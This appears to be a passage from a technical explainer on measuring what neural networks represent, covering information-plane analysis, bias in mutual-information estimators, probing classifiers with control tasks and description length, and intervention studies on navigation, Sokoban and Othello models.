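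The cleanest recent test uses networks whose units can only be on or off, which makes the information finite without bins or added noise. In *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) trained 375 such networks on four datasets and concentrated on layers small enough to measure reliably. Compression was common, and in most experiments with weight decay (a penalty that keeps weights small), I(X;M) ended at least 25% below its maximum. In one kind of network trained on handwritten digits, it ended slightly above log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, as if the last hidden layer had reduced the images to little more than one pattern per digit.

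In the binary networks that Nothnagel and Geiger plotted, I(X;M) was highest at the first pass. They suggest that the initial rise in ordinary networks may come from binning too, because small starting weights put all the activations into a few central bins. The first row of the table shows the same effect in one unit.

They found no consistent benefit from compression. Across 19 combinations of dataset, network type and layer, lower I(X;M) was associated with significantly higher accuracy in 4 and significantly lower accuracy in 12, although two of those 12 involved layers too wide for reliable measurement. I(X;M) can be low either because a layer drops irrelevant detail or because it fails to capture the task. The comparisons also pool networks with different amounts of weight decay, so some of the correlations may reflect how well the amount of weight decay suited the task.

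Experiments on larger models have not settled the dispute. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) reports that a language model with 7 billion parameters first gained information about its outputs and then compressed its inputs, while a smaller model completed only the first phase. As before, though, the estimate for continuous activations is finite only under an added assumption. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) attributes the late compression phase to neural collapse, in which the activations for each class converge on their average. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) reformulates the theory in response to the objections.

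The general claim that deep networks succeed because they compress has not held up. Some networks do compress, and the binary networks show that this compression is not always an artefact of binning.

### Bits that appear by chance

Even when the quantity is finite and well defined, a limited sample can distort it. Two independent variables share no information, but their recorded frequencies will almost never be exactly independent. Any deviation counts as positive information, so the errors don't cancel out. For a world variable with a states, an internal state with b states and N independent samples, simple counting produces on average about

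(a − 1)(b − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

even when nothing is shared. The formula follows from a standard statistical test of independence. Under independence, 2N ln 2 times the estimated information approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with (a − 1)(b − 1) degrees of freedom, and the mean of that distribution equals its degrees of freedom.

With 4 world states, 64 internal states and 1,000 samples, the bias is 3 × 63/1,386 = 0.14 bits, so a measured value of 0.15 bits would be no evidence of a connection. The bias in R is larger because conditioning on the sensors divides the data. If the sensors have eight equally common readings, each reading leaves only 125 samples, and the bias rises to about 1 bit out of a possible 2. The block-catching measurements avoid this bias because they cover every starting condition.

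Counting can also give too low a figure. When Nothnagel and Geiger generated 1,000 strings of independent random bits, the estimated entropy was accurate for strings of a few bits but began to fall short at around seven or eight. It then levelled off at log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, however long they made the strings, because every string in the sample had become unique. By their criterion, 10,000 samples are enough for a layer of about ten binary units, but eight units with 8-bit activations would need about 10³⁵.

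Shuffling is a simple check for the upward bias. The experimenter randomly reassigns the recorded world states among the internal states and repeats the calculation. This breaks any real connection between the two but keeps the frequency of each state. The average estimate over many shuffles approximates the bias, and the share of shuffled estimates that match or exceed the original shows how easily chance could have produced it.

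The shuffle should exchange whole runs rather than single moments, because consecutive moments in a run resemble each other. For R, it should exchange internal states only between moments with the same sensor reading, because a wider shuffle would also destroy the connection between internal state and sensors.

When every recorded internal state is unique, each seems to identify its world state perfectly, both before and after shuffling. Shuffling therefore reveals the problem, but subtracting the shuffled baseline leaves zero whether or not the internal states are related to the world states. Shuffling also can't help with I(X;M) when each input occurs only once, as in the 2017 experiment. The calculated value is then the entropy of the binned activations, which doesn't depend on how they are paired with inputs. Shuffling can't show whether the bins were a sensible choice either.

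### A limit on guarantees

A better estimator can reduce these errors, but McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that none can guarantee a large value from a modest sample. They consider any procedure that turns N samples into a number and, whatever the true distribution, keeps that number at or below the true mutual information with a probability of at least 99%. If N is at least 50, then with a probability of at least 96% the number will be no higher than

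2 ln N + 5 nats

where a nat is the natural-logarithm unit, equal to 1.44 bits. For 1,000 samples the ceiling is 18.8 nats, or about 27 bits. Guaranteeing 100 bits in this way would take roughly 9 × 10¹³ samples.

The proof uses the fact that a sample may not show how few states there are. A thousand draws from 100 million equally likely states will almost certainly include no repeats, just as if there were infinitely many states. A procedure guaranteed never to overestimate entropy has to allow for the smaller number. With N draws, repeats are likely only when the number of states is not much larger than N², so the procedure can't safely report an entropy much above ln N² = 2 ln N. Mutual information between discrete variables can't exceed the entropy of either, so the same limit applies to estimates of it. McAllester and Stratos extend the result to continuous variables by dividing them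 into bins.

McAllester and Stratos argue informally that the bound behind MINE, the estimator Lambrechts and colleagues used, has a lower ceiling of ln N. The bound subtracts the logarithm of an average over shuffled pairs, and very rare pairs with enormous scores can dominate that average. A sample of N pairs may easily miss an event with probability 1/N, so a cautious estimate has to allow for one. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in the original proof that MINE needs only a moderate number of samples.

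The limit applies to guarantees that hold for every distribution. An estimate of 6 or 7 bits, like those for the T-maze, is well below the limit for a few thousand samples, and known facts about the distribution can justify larger estimates. McAllester and Stratos propose estimating the entropies H(X) and H(X|Y) separately and subtracting. This method has no guarantee, but it did better than the existing lower bounds in their tests on artificial data.

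### Estimators without bins

Nearest-neighbour estimators replace fixed bins with distances between samples. The common version by Kraskov and colleagues (2004) takes a sample, finds the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour in both variables together, and counts how many samples lie within that distance in each variable alone. If these counts are n₁ and n₂, the sample contributes roughly log₂(kN / n₁n₂) bits, where N is the total number of samples. With N = 1,000 and k = 5, independent variables might typically give counts of 70 and 71, or about 0 bits. If the variables are closely related, samples close in one tend to be close in the other, and counts of 20 and 20 would give 3.6 bits.

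These methods work well in low dimensions but often poorly in high dimensions, so researchers turned to neural estimators such as MINE and InfoNCE. InfoNCE trains a network to pick a sample's true partner out of a batch. Newer methods model the probability distributions themselves, for example by learning reversible transformations of the data.

Benchmarks have not identified a single best estimator. *A Benchmark Suite for Evaluating Neural Mutual Information Estimators on Unstructured Datasets* (2024) concentrates on neural estimators because earlier comparisons had found them better with large samples and many dimensions. In *NMINE* (2026), a neural estimator of normalised mutual information was more accurate than a nearest-neighbour method on Gaussian data with one to eight dimensions, but hidden activations are rarely Gaussian. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual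 Information Estimation* (2026) disputes the common conclusion that the estimators that need the most computation are always best, and identifies cases that are especially difficult for each class of methods. A good result on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that an estimator will be accurate on a particular network.

Testing the estimate on the data at hand is more useful. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) proposes a procedure that works with any estimator and includes a rule for when to stop training, repeated estimates on smaller subsets of the data, and confidence intervals. If the estimate keeps changing as the subsets grow, the full sample is probably too small, and the trend shows whether the estimate is too high or too low.

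Some researchers now avoid estimating information in bits. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, measure how well a trained decoder can reconstruct a layer's input from its output. In simple cases where they could calculate the true information, their measure with the best possible decoder ranked representations in nearly the same order as the true information (rank correlation 0.97). The rankings agreed less closely when they restricted the decoder.

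### Reporting an estimate

Anyone who publishes a figure in bits for a hidden layer should state:

- the noise or binning that makes the quantity finite, whether the network actually runs with it, and how the figure changes at finer and coarser settings;
- the estimator and its settings, such as the number of neighbours or the rule for ending training;
- the number of independent samples, which may be much smaller than the number of recorded moments, and the estimates from smaller subsets;
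- the value for shuffled data and the way the shuffle was done;
- the result of the same estimator on data of similar size and dimension whose information is known, such as random bits with a planted connection.

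## What a probing classifier measures that mutual information does not

A probe gives a figure in bits without bins, added noise or nearest neighbours. The experimenter freezes the network, runs it through many situations, and records its activations M and the value of a world variable E. The experimenter then trains the probe on some of these records to predict E from M, assigning a probability q(e|m) to each possible value of E, and tests it on the rest. All the records from a run should go into either the training set or the test set. Otherwise, the probe could score well just by matching test records to near copies in the training set.

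### From prediction error to bits

The usual score is accuracy, the share of test cases in which the answer the probe rates most probable is right. A score in bits requires the cross-entropy C, which is the average of −log₂ q(e|m) over the test cases. A test case scores 1 bit if the probe gives the right answer a probability of 1/2, and 3 bits if the probability is 1/8.

If the probe's probabilities matched the true ones exactly, C would equal the conditional entropy H(E|M). Any other probabilities add a penalty D, which is never negative:

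C = H(E|M) + D, where D is the average of log₂ [ p(e|m) / q(e|m) ]

Subtracting C from the entropy of E therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information:

I(E;M) = H(E) − C + D ≥ H(E) − C

Suppose the world has four equally likely states, or 2 bits of entropy, and the probe's cross-entropy is 0.5 bits. The activations then carry at least 1.5 of those 2 bits. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) applied the bound to BERT, a language model that represents each word in a sentence by a list of numbers, called an embedding, which also depends on the other words. The part of speech of an English word (noun, verb and so on) had an entropy of 3.61 bits, and the probe's cross-entropy was 0.23 bits, so the embeddings carried about 3.38 bits or more.

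High accuracy doesn't guarantee a useful bound on mutual information. The memory cell that matches a block's size 90% of the time carries 0.531 bits about it. A probe that reads this cell and always assigns 99.9% probability to its answer is still right 90% of the time, but its cross-entropy is 0.998 bits, so the bound is almost zero. In *Cosine Misleads* (2026), probes on five versions of a vision-language model predicted the answers to multiple-choice questions much better than they predicted random labels. In three of the five, the cross-entropy still exceeded the entropy of the answers, so the bound was zero.

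The inequality holds for the expected cross-entropy, which a test set only approximates, but not for the cross-entropy on the training data, which a large enough probe can push towards zero by memorising. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) also splits the cross-entropy into these terms, and the split shows that a poor score can mean either that M carries little information or that the probe is bad at extracting it.

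### Equal information before and after processing

Pimentel and colleagues hold that probing should estimate mutual information. It follows that researchers should always use the best-performing probe, however complex, because it has the smallest D and so gives the tightest bound. But Pimentel and colleagues also show that a perfect probe would reveal nothing about the network.

BERT computes its embeddings from the sentence, so by the data processing inequality they can't carry more information about parts of speech than the sentence does. If different sentences always produce different embeddings, one can in principle recover the sentence from them, so they can't carry less either. A perfect probe would therefore measure the same amount of information in the raw text as in the embeddings. That amount is a property of English, namely how far a sentence determines the parts of speech of its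 words.

Pimentel and colleagues assumed that different inputs always have different embeddings. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025), Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved something similar for decoder-only transformers, which generate text from left to right. They showed that two different prompts have zero probability of producing the same final activations if the model starts with random weights and is trained in the ordinary way. They also found no such collision in billions of tests on six models, and their algorithm reconstructs the exact prompt from a layer's activations. However, the proof treats activations as exact real numbers, and computers store them with finite precision, as *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes.

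The argument also applies to agents. If an agent's hidden state is an invertible scramble of its history, such as an encrypted list of every observation and action, it carries as much information about the world as any hidden state can. In the deterministic T-maze of length 50, that is all 6.67 bits, including the location of the treasure. A network that kept its position in one unit and the treasure's location in another would also carry 6.67 bits. But an agent that can't decrypt its scrambled state will take the wrong arm half the time.

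This also complicates Lambrechts and colleagues' finding that information about the belief rises during training. Their estimator relies on a trained scoring network, so it too measures only the information that network can extract. Some of the measured rise may come from information that was already present and became easier to extract.

*Why Finite Intelligence Works in an Infinite World* (2026) formalizes the scramble with a one-way permutation, a function that is easy to compute and reversible in principle, but infeasible to undo in practice. The task is to say whether a random selection from n random bits contains an odd number of ones. This takes only a quick count with the original bits, but no efficient method does noticeably better than guessing with the scrambled bits, even though they carry the same n bits of information. The result assumes that one-way permutations exist, which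 most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

### Information relative to a predictor

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, changed the measure so that it depends on who is trying to extract the information. They start with a predictive family V, the set of predictors that the observer can use, such as all linear probes. Let H_V(E|M) be the lowest cross-entropy that any predictor in V can reach from M, and H_V(E) the lowest it can reach without M. The usable information is

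I_V(M→E) = H_V(E) − H_V(E|M)

The family V must include predictors that ignore M, so that usable information is never negative. If V includes every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information. With a smaller family, processing M can increase usable information. For example, decrypting a message adds nothing to its mutual information with the sender's plans, but for a reader who can't break the cipher, it can raise the usable information from zero to the full amount.

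XOR shows this on a small scale. Take again the two memory cells that record a block's size only in combination, agreeing if the block is large and differing if it is small. Together they carry 1 bit about size. A linear probe computes a score w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + b and turns it into a probability that the block is large. Each cell is on half the time for large blocks and half the time for small ones, so moving the weights slightly away from zero doesn't improve the predictions. The cross-entropy of such a probe has no separate dips elsewhere, so zero weights are the best it can do. It gives both sizes 50%, its cross-entropy is 1 bit, and the usable information is 0 bits. (A linear probe with a threshold can still get three of the four combinations right, but its error on the fourth costs more in cross-entropy than it gains on the other three.)

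Suppose the network adds a third cell that is on only when the other two are. The sum m₁ + m₂ − 2m₃ is 0 when the first two cells agree and 1 when they differ. A linear probe can now predict the size with arbitrarily high confidence, so the usable information rises to 1 bit, while the mutual information stays at 1 bit.

The probe's result, H(E) − C, is therefore a lower bound on the mutual information, and if training has found a nearly optimal member of the family, it also estimates the usable information. When a linear probe fails on XOR, it correctly measures the information that linear probes can use. Xu and colleagues also prove that for simple enough families, the error in estimating usable information shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N with N samples, but there is no comparable guarantee for unrestricted mutual information.

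The researcher has to choose V, the family of allowed probes. For an agent, a sensible choice is the set of functions the rest of its network can compute. If the motors take a weighted sum of the hidden units, a linear probe tests whether they could use the information directly, while a deeper probe tests whether an agent with more layers could. If one family fails to recover the information, that is only weak evidence that another would fail. For example, *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a nonlinear probe that recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages.

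### Random labels as a control

A large probe raises the opposite worry, that it may learn the task itself instead of reading an answer the network has already computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this with labels that only the probe could learn. They used ELMo, a language model with two LSTM layers on top of its word embeddings, and about 40,000 training sentences in which every word had one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. The probe can learn these tags only by memorising them word by word. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

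| Probe on ELMo's first LSTM layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to 10 dimensions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units is barely better at the real task than the linear one, but it can memorise nearly the whole random vocabulary. Its score on the real tags is therefore much weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes. Dropout, which restrains a network by randomly switching off units during training, didn't reliably help.

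Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. Linear probes reached 97.2% accuracy on ELMo's first LSTM layer and 96.6% on the second, but their selectivity was 26.0 and 31.4, respectively. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to extract from the first layer, and that the probe uses it as a shortcut. Probing an untrained version of the LSTM gave 96.3% accuracy, close to the trained second layer, but a selectivity of only 20.6.

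Pimentel and colleagues object that probes score higher on selectivity for being bad at memorising, although memorising words is part of knowing a language. They also see no difference between a probe that learns the task and a representation that encodes it. They are right in terms of mutual information, because a random tag depends only on the word, and any embedding that identifies the word therefore contains full information about the tag. The control measures how easily a probe can map the embedding to an arbitrary label, which is a matter of usable information.

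Later results show the same difficulty. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one method reached 74.48% on random tags, so it looked unselective, although other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a representation can't encode random labels. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) found negative selectivity for two grammatical properties throughout a model's training. These properties depended on context and were harder to extract than word identity, so negative selectivity doesn't mean that a model lacks the property.

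A control has to be designed for the shortcut that a probe might use. For an agent in a maze, the shortcut may be the time step or the location. A similar problem arises in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), where probes predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Transplants of earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position in the reasoning. One of the paper's controls shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, so their performance did not depend on position alone.

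### Counting the cost of the probe

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) include the probe's complexity in the score. They imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels. The score is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit all the labels, including any bits the receiver needs to learn the probe. Voita and Titov calculate this in two ways.

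The online code transmits the labels in blocks. The sender encodes the first 0.1% as if every label were equally likely, at log₂ K bits each for K labels. Both sides then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to encode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue, roughly doubling the amount of data each time. If a few examples are enough to learn the rule, most of the labels cost very little. The total is

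L = t₁ log₂ K + Σ (bits for each later block, using the probe trained on the earlier ones)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block.

The variational code explicitly includes the bits needed to describe the probe's weights. It replaces each weight with a probability distribution and adds more bits the further that distribution is from one agreed in advance. Weights that can be imprecise need few bits, and training removes units that add more bits than they save.

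Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment on ELMo with a probe that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. The lengths below are for the online code, in thousands of bits:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags (%) | Accuracy, random tags (%) | Length, real tags | Length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| First LSTM layer | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
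| Second LSTM layer | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On the word embeddings, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but transmitting the random tags took about 1.7 times as many bits. Across ten probe designs on this layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, while description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. The variational code also shows how large a probe each task needs. On the first LSTM layer, training cut the probe's two hidden layers to 55 and 35 units for the real tags, and to 272 and 260 for the random ones.

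Description length also separates trained networks from random ones more clearly than accuracy does. Voita and Titov replaced ELMo's weights above the word embeddings with random ones and trained probes to label phrases by grammatical type. Accuracy on the first LSTM layer fell from 86.4% to 77.6%, while the online code's length nearly doubled, from 570,000 to 1,081,000 bits. If neither version loses information about its input, mutual information with the labels would be the same for both.

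These lengths depend on the amount of data as well as on the network. With more data, the bits needed to learn the probe are spread over more labels, so the length per label approaches the best cross-entropy that the chosen family of probes can reach. The choice of family therefore still matters, though the results are less sensitive to a probe's exact size. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) defines a related measure. It takes the shortest description of the data that an observer with limited computing power can find, and counts only the part that describes the model. This part measures the structure such an observer can learn from the data, and excludes what remains unpredictable.

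### Probing beyond a baseline

A probe may also succeed because of information that was already easy to read from the network's input. Most English words have one usual part of speech, so the word alone is usually enough to predict the tag. Researchers often correct for this by training one probe on the network's activations and another on a baseline, such as plain word embeddings, and subtracting the baseline's score from the first. But a layer that encoded the part of speech only for ambiguous words would score worse than the baseline, even though it would contain the very information the baseline lacks.

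To avoid this, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, give the baseline B to both probes. One probe receives B and the activations, and the other receives B and a row of zeros. The difference in their cross-entropies estimates

I_V(M→E|B) = H_V(E|B) − H_V(E|B,M)

In ELMo, subtracting the scores gave 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information for the first LSTM layer and 0.16 for the second, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. Half of the apparent loss between the layers was therefore information that the word embeddings already supplied. In RoBERTa, a transformer with twelve layers, part-of-speech information seemed to fade in the later layers, but the part that the word embeddings lacked persisted into much deeper layers. Conditioning did not change the trend for named entities or sentiment.

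With unrestricted predictors, subtracting the baseline's information and conditioning on the baseline give the same answer whenever the baseline can be computed from the activations. Pimentel and colleagues relied on this when they compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same embedding in every context. They estimated that BERT had 0.16 bits more part-of-speech information than fastText in English, but the difference was negative in six of the eleven languages they tested, including −0.06 bits in Basque. The true difference can't be negative here, and they attribute the result to the difficulty of training good probes on limited data. A probe given both embeddings could have ignored BERT and matched the baseline, at least with enough training data.

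If the baseline is the agent's current sensor state S, conditional probing has the same form as R:

I_V(M→E|S) = H_V(E|S) − H_V(E|M,S)

R is the special case in which V includes every predictor. Both measures are zero for the digital camera, but they differ for the scrambled memory, whose internal state is E XOR S. Its R is 1 bit, while a linear probe that receives both S and M extracts nothing. If the agent's motors can only add up weighted inputs, the probe's lower figure better indicates what the agent can do with its memory at that moment.

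The baseline can include more than the current reading. A block-catching agent that only stores its previous sensor reading has an R of 0.35 bits about the block's direction. Adding the previous reading to the baseline reduces this to zero. If another agent's R stays above zero with this baseline, the remaining information must come from earlier readings or from the agent's own actions.

*Beyond Decodability* (2026) reverses the direction of prediction. Its encoding probe reconstructs a network's activations from several properties at once and measures how much each contributes while controlling for the others. This shows which properties account for most of the variation in the activations, but a property that contributes little may still be easy to extract and important to the task.

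Accidental correlations in the test ensemble can mislead a probe too, and fresh examples from the same ensemble won't expose the mistake. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots from images and instructions, therefore distinguishes weak from strong decodability. A mug's height is weakly decodable if a probe can predict it in images like those it trained on. For strong decodability, the predicted height must also rise when the experimenter edits the image to raise the mug. The robot may still not use the signal. The paper tests this separately by writing a new height into the activations and checking whether the robot reaches for the mug at that height.

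## Maps, plans and game boards: probes checked by intervention

Researchers have combined decoding with interventions in models that control robots and in three other trained systems: blind agents that navigate buildings, an agent that solves box-pushing puzzles, and a transformer that learned a board game from lists of moves.

### Blind agents and floor plans

Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained agents to walk to a given point in an unfamiliar building. At every step, an agent received the goal's coordinates, its own position and its heading, all relative to where it started. It had no camera or sense of touch. It could move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees to either side or stop, and it succeeded if it stopped within 20 centimetres of the goal. Its internal state was 3,072 numbers in a three-layer LSTM,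 reset at the start of every episode. The agents trained for about two billion steps in virtual copies of real houses. They were rewarded for approaching and reaching the goal, and neither the reward nor the architecture involved maps.

In new buildings the agents reached the goal 95.1% of the time. Their average efficiency was 62.9%, where efficiency is the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the agent's route, or zero if the agent fails. A simple rule that heads for the goal and follows any wall in the way scored 46% on this measure, even with an oracle telling it which way to turn at each wall. Agents that could remember only the latest step almost never reached the goal, and performance rose with memory length up to about 1,000 steps.

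A blind agent can detect a wall only when a step forward moves it less than it should. A linear probe on the agent's internal state identified whether the last action had ended in a collision with 98% accuracy. A probe using just ten of the state's 3,072 numbers reached 96%.

To look for maps, Wijmans and colleagues trained a multi-layer decoder to take the agent's final internal state and draw the floor plan around its route. They scored each drawing by dividing the area it shared with the true plan by the total area the two covered. The average score was 32.5%, compared with 12.5% when they led a network with random weights along the same routes and decoded its memory instead. This control matters because the decoder learns what houses are usually like. For example, if an agent has followed one wall, the decoder often adds a parallel one, as in a corridor.

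When an agent had reached its goal, they then copied its final internal state into a second blind agent, placed this agent at the original starting point and sent it to the same goal. The second agent's efficiency was 85.0%. It left out loops that the first agent had walked and cut through space that the first agent had never entered. The copied state helped about as much on the way back from the goal to the start.

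The rise from 62.9% to 85.0% overstates what the memory contributed. The second agent ran only the episodes in which the first had succeeded, and leaving out the failures raises the first agent's efficiency to about 66% (62.9/0.951). The fairer comparison is with second agents that started with a blank memory or the memory of a random network. These two groups did about equally well, and agents with the transplanted memory did 13 percentage points better.

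The second agent learned to use such memories through its own training, so it is in effect a probe whose output is a route. Its success shows that the first agent's memory holds enough information about the building to shorten a route, in a form that a similar network can learn to use. It does not show whether the first agent relied on the same information while walking. Testing that would require altering the first agent's memory in the middle of a journey.

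What the memory retains depends on the task. Decoders that predicted the agent's past positions made larger errors for positions on a detour, as if the agent had discarded detours from its memory. Wijmans and colleagues found no conclusive evidence of a decodable map in agents with a depth camera, even though these agents also received all the blind agents' inputs. They suspect that maps emerge only when the task has no easier solution.

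### A plan for pushing boxes

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, decoded what an agent was going to do next. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it must push four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 board. It cannot pull a box, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent is model-free, meaning it has no separate component for predicting how the board will change. *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) introduced the design. In that paper, the agent earned 10 points for solving a puzzle, 1 for each box pushed onto a target and −1 for each box pushed off one, with a small penalty for every step. The version Bush and colleagues studied has three recurrent layers, each of which keeps 32 numbers for every square and updates them three times before each move.

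For every square, Bush and colleagues chose two variables: the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. Either variable can also take the value "never". A linear probe predicted a variable's value for one square from that square's 32 numbers in one layer.

The correct answer for most squares is "never", so a probe could achieve high accuracy by always giving that answer. Bush and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which reaches 1 only if a probe finds every case of a value without false alarms, and averaged it over the five values. Baseline probes, which received only the contents of the same square on the board, scored 0.23 for the agent's moves and 0.25 for box pushes. Probes on the network scored between 0.80 and 0.93. When the baseline probes also received the eight neighbouring squares, their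 scores rose to 0.46 and 0.52, so part of the plan can be read from a small patch of the board, but probes on the same patch of the network still scored at least 0.88.

Mutual information alone could not have detected this plan. The whole board is visible, and the agent's memory is blank at the start of a puzzle, so after the first observation the board determines the internal state. R is then exactly zero, as it is for the digital camera. The network adds computation, which makes the plan easier to read.

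In a further experiment, Bush and colleagues forced the agent to stand still for five steps before its first move, which gave it 15 extra rounds of updating while the board stayed the same. The probes' scores improved over these rounds, so this computation increased the usable information about the plan even though the agent received no new information about the puzzle. The extra time also helped the agent solve puzzles. In one set, it had to avoid blocking a corridor with a box. It needed no waiting steps to solve at least half of the puzzles with the shortest corridors, but three to solve at least half of those with the longest.

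To test whether the plan guides behaviour, Bush and colleagues built 200 puzzles in which the agent could take a short or a long path, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Left alone, it takes the short option. They changed the plan by adding a probe's weights to the activations:

g′ = g + w

Here g is the list of 32 numbers for a square, and w is the list of the probe's weights for the value the experimenters want to write. They wrote "never" on the squares of the short route and the appropriate direction on the first square of the long one. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route. As a control, they added random vectors of similar length.

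| Layer | Probe score, agent's moves | Agent takes long path (%) | With random vectors (%) | Probe score, box pushes | Box takes long route (%) | With random vectors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 0.87 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 0.93 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 0.87 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The edits worked far more often than the random vectors, which is good evidence that the decoded plan influences what the agent does. But the random vectors also worked surprisingly often, and their success varied widely between vectors. Some of them probably made the agent avoid the short route just by disturbing those squares. Without this control, the 56.2% success rate for the boxes in layer 1 would look more impressive than it is.

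The probes scored highest in layer 2 for both variables, but the edits worked best in layer 3, so the layer where a plan is easiest to decode is not necessarily the one where changing it has the most effect.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) also reports successful linear probes on this kind of agent. The probes for box directions had an F1 score of 84% in an agent with three layers and three updates per move, but 60% in an agent with one layer and one update per move.

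### Black and white, mine and yours

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. A new disc flips any line of opposing discs that it encloses, and every move has to flip at least one. The legal moves therefore depend on the colours of discs all over the board.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. It received only the names of the squares where the players had placed discs, and nothing about the board or the rules. After training, its top-ranked move was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% before. Memorised games don't explain this accuracy, because the error rate on ordinary games was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues removed every game with a particular opening move from the training data.

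They then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the 27% or so they got wrong on a network with random weights. Probes with one hidden layer got as few as 1.7% wrong, but on the random network they did hardly better than linear probes. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board in an essentially nonlinear way.

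In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) changed the labels instead of the probe, marking each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. Linear probes then classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 75% when the discs were labelled black and white.

The lower figure is about what a probe would score if it could recognise empty squares but had to guess the colours. About 53% of squares are empty on average, and guessing gets half of the remaining 47% right, for a total of about 76%.

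A disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn, so its colour is the XOR of its owner and the player to move. A linear probe misses the colour for the same reason that it misses a block's size stored in the agreement of two memory cells. Mutual information can't help choose between the colour and owner labels, because anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one into the other, and the uncertainty left about the board is the same. But a linear probe can read the board almost perfectly with owner labels and hardly at all with colour labels. When a probe fails, the network may still encode the variable in a slightly different form from the one the experimenter expected.

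Both groups edited the board encoded in the network's activations. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations step by step until their nonlinear probe showed a change to one square. They had to repeat this in successive layers because later layers still drew on unedited information about earlier moves and partly restored the original board. They compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board and counted the moves that were missing or wrong. The average was 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. For boards that no legal game can produce, it was 0.06, compared with 2.59.

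Nanda and colleagues got similar results by adding the linear probe's vector for "mine", "yours" or "empty" in each layer. Flipping a disc left an average of 0.10 errors, and removing one left 0.02. This is strong evidence that the network uses the variable they chose, because adding the one vector for "mine" correctly changes a whole set of predicted moves.

The network probably doesn't rely only on its internal board to find legal moves. In the second half of a game, the correct moves often appear in an earlier layer than the correct board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough once few squares are empty. Editing the internal board still worked in late positions, leaving 0.112 errors, so the board influences the prediction there even if the network could sometimes do without it.

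Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. All seven learned features of the board layout, and these features were very similar across models.

### Patching, steering and sparse autoencoders

Several methods for studying activations give results that mutual information can't, though they leave out things that it measures.

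**Activation patching** needs two runs that differ in a chosen respect, such as one with a large block and one with a small block. The experimenter records an activation in the first run, inserts it at the same place in the second, and lets the second run continue. If y is some measure of the output, the result is the share of the difference that the patch carries over:

effect = (y patched − y second) / (y first − y second)

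Repeating the patch at many places shows where the difference between the two runs matters. Ehrlich and colleagues replaced a transformer's belief with one from another sequence by patching only a few directions in the activations.

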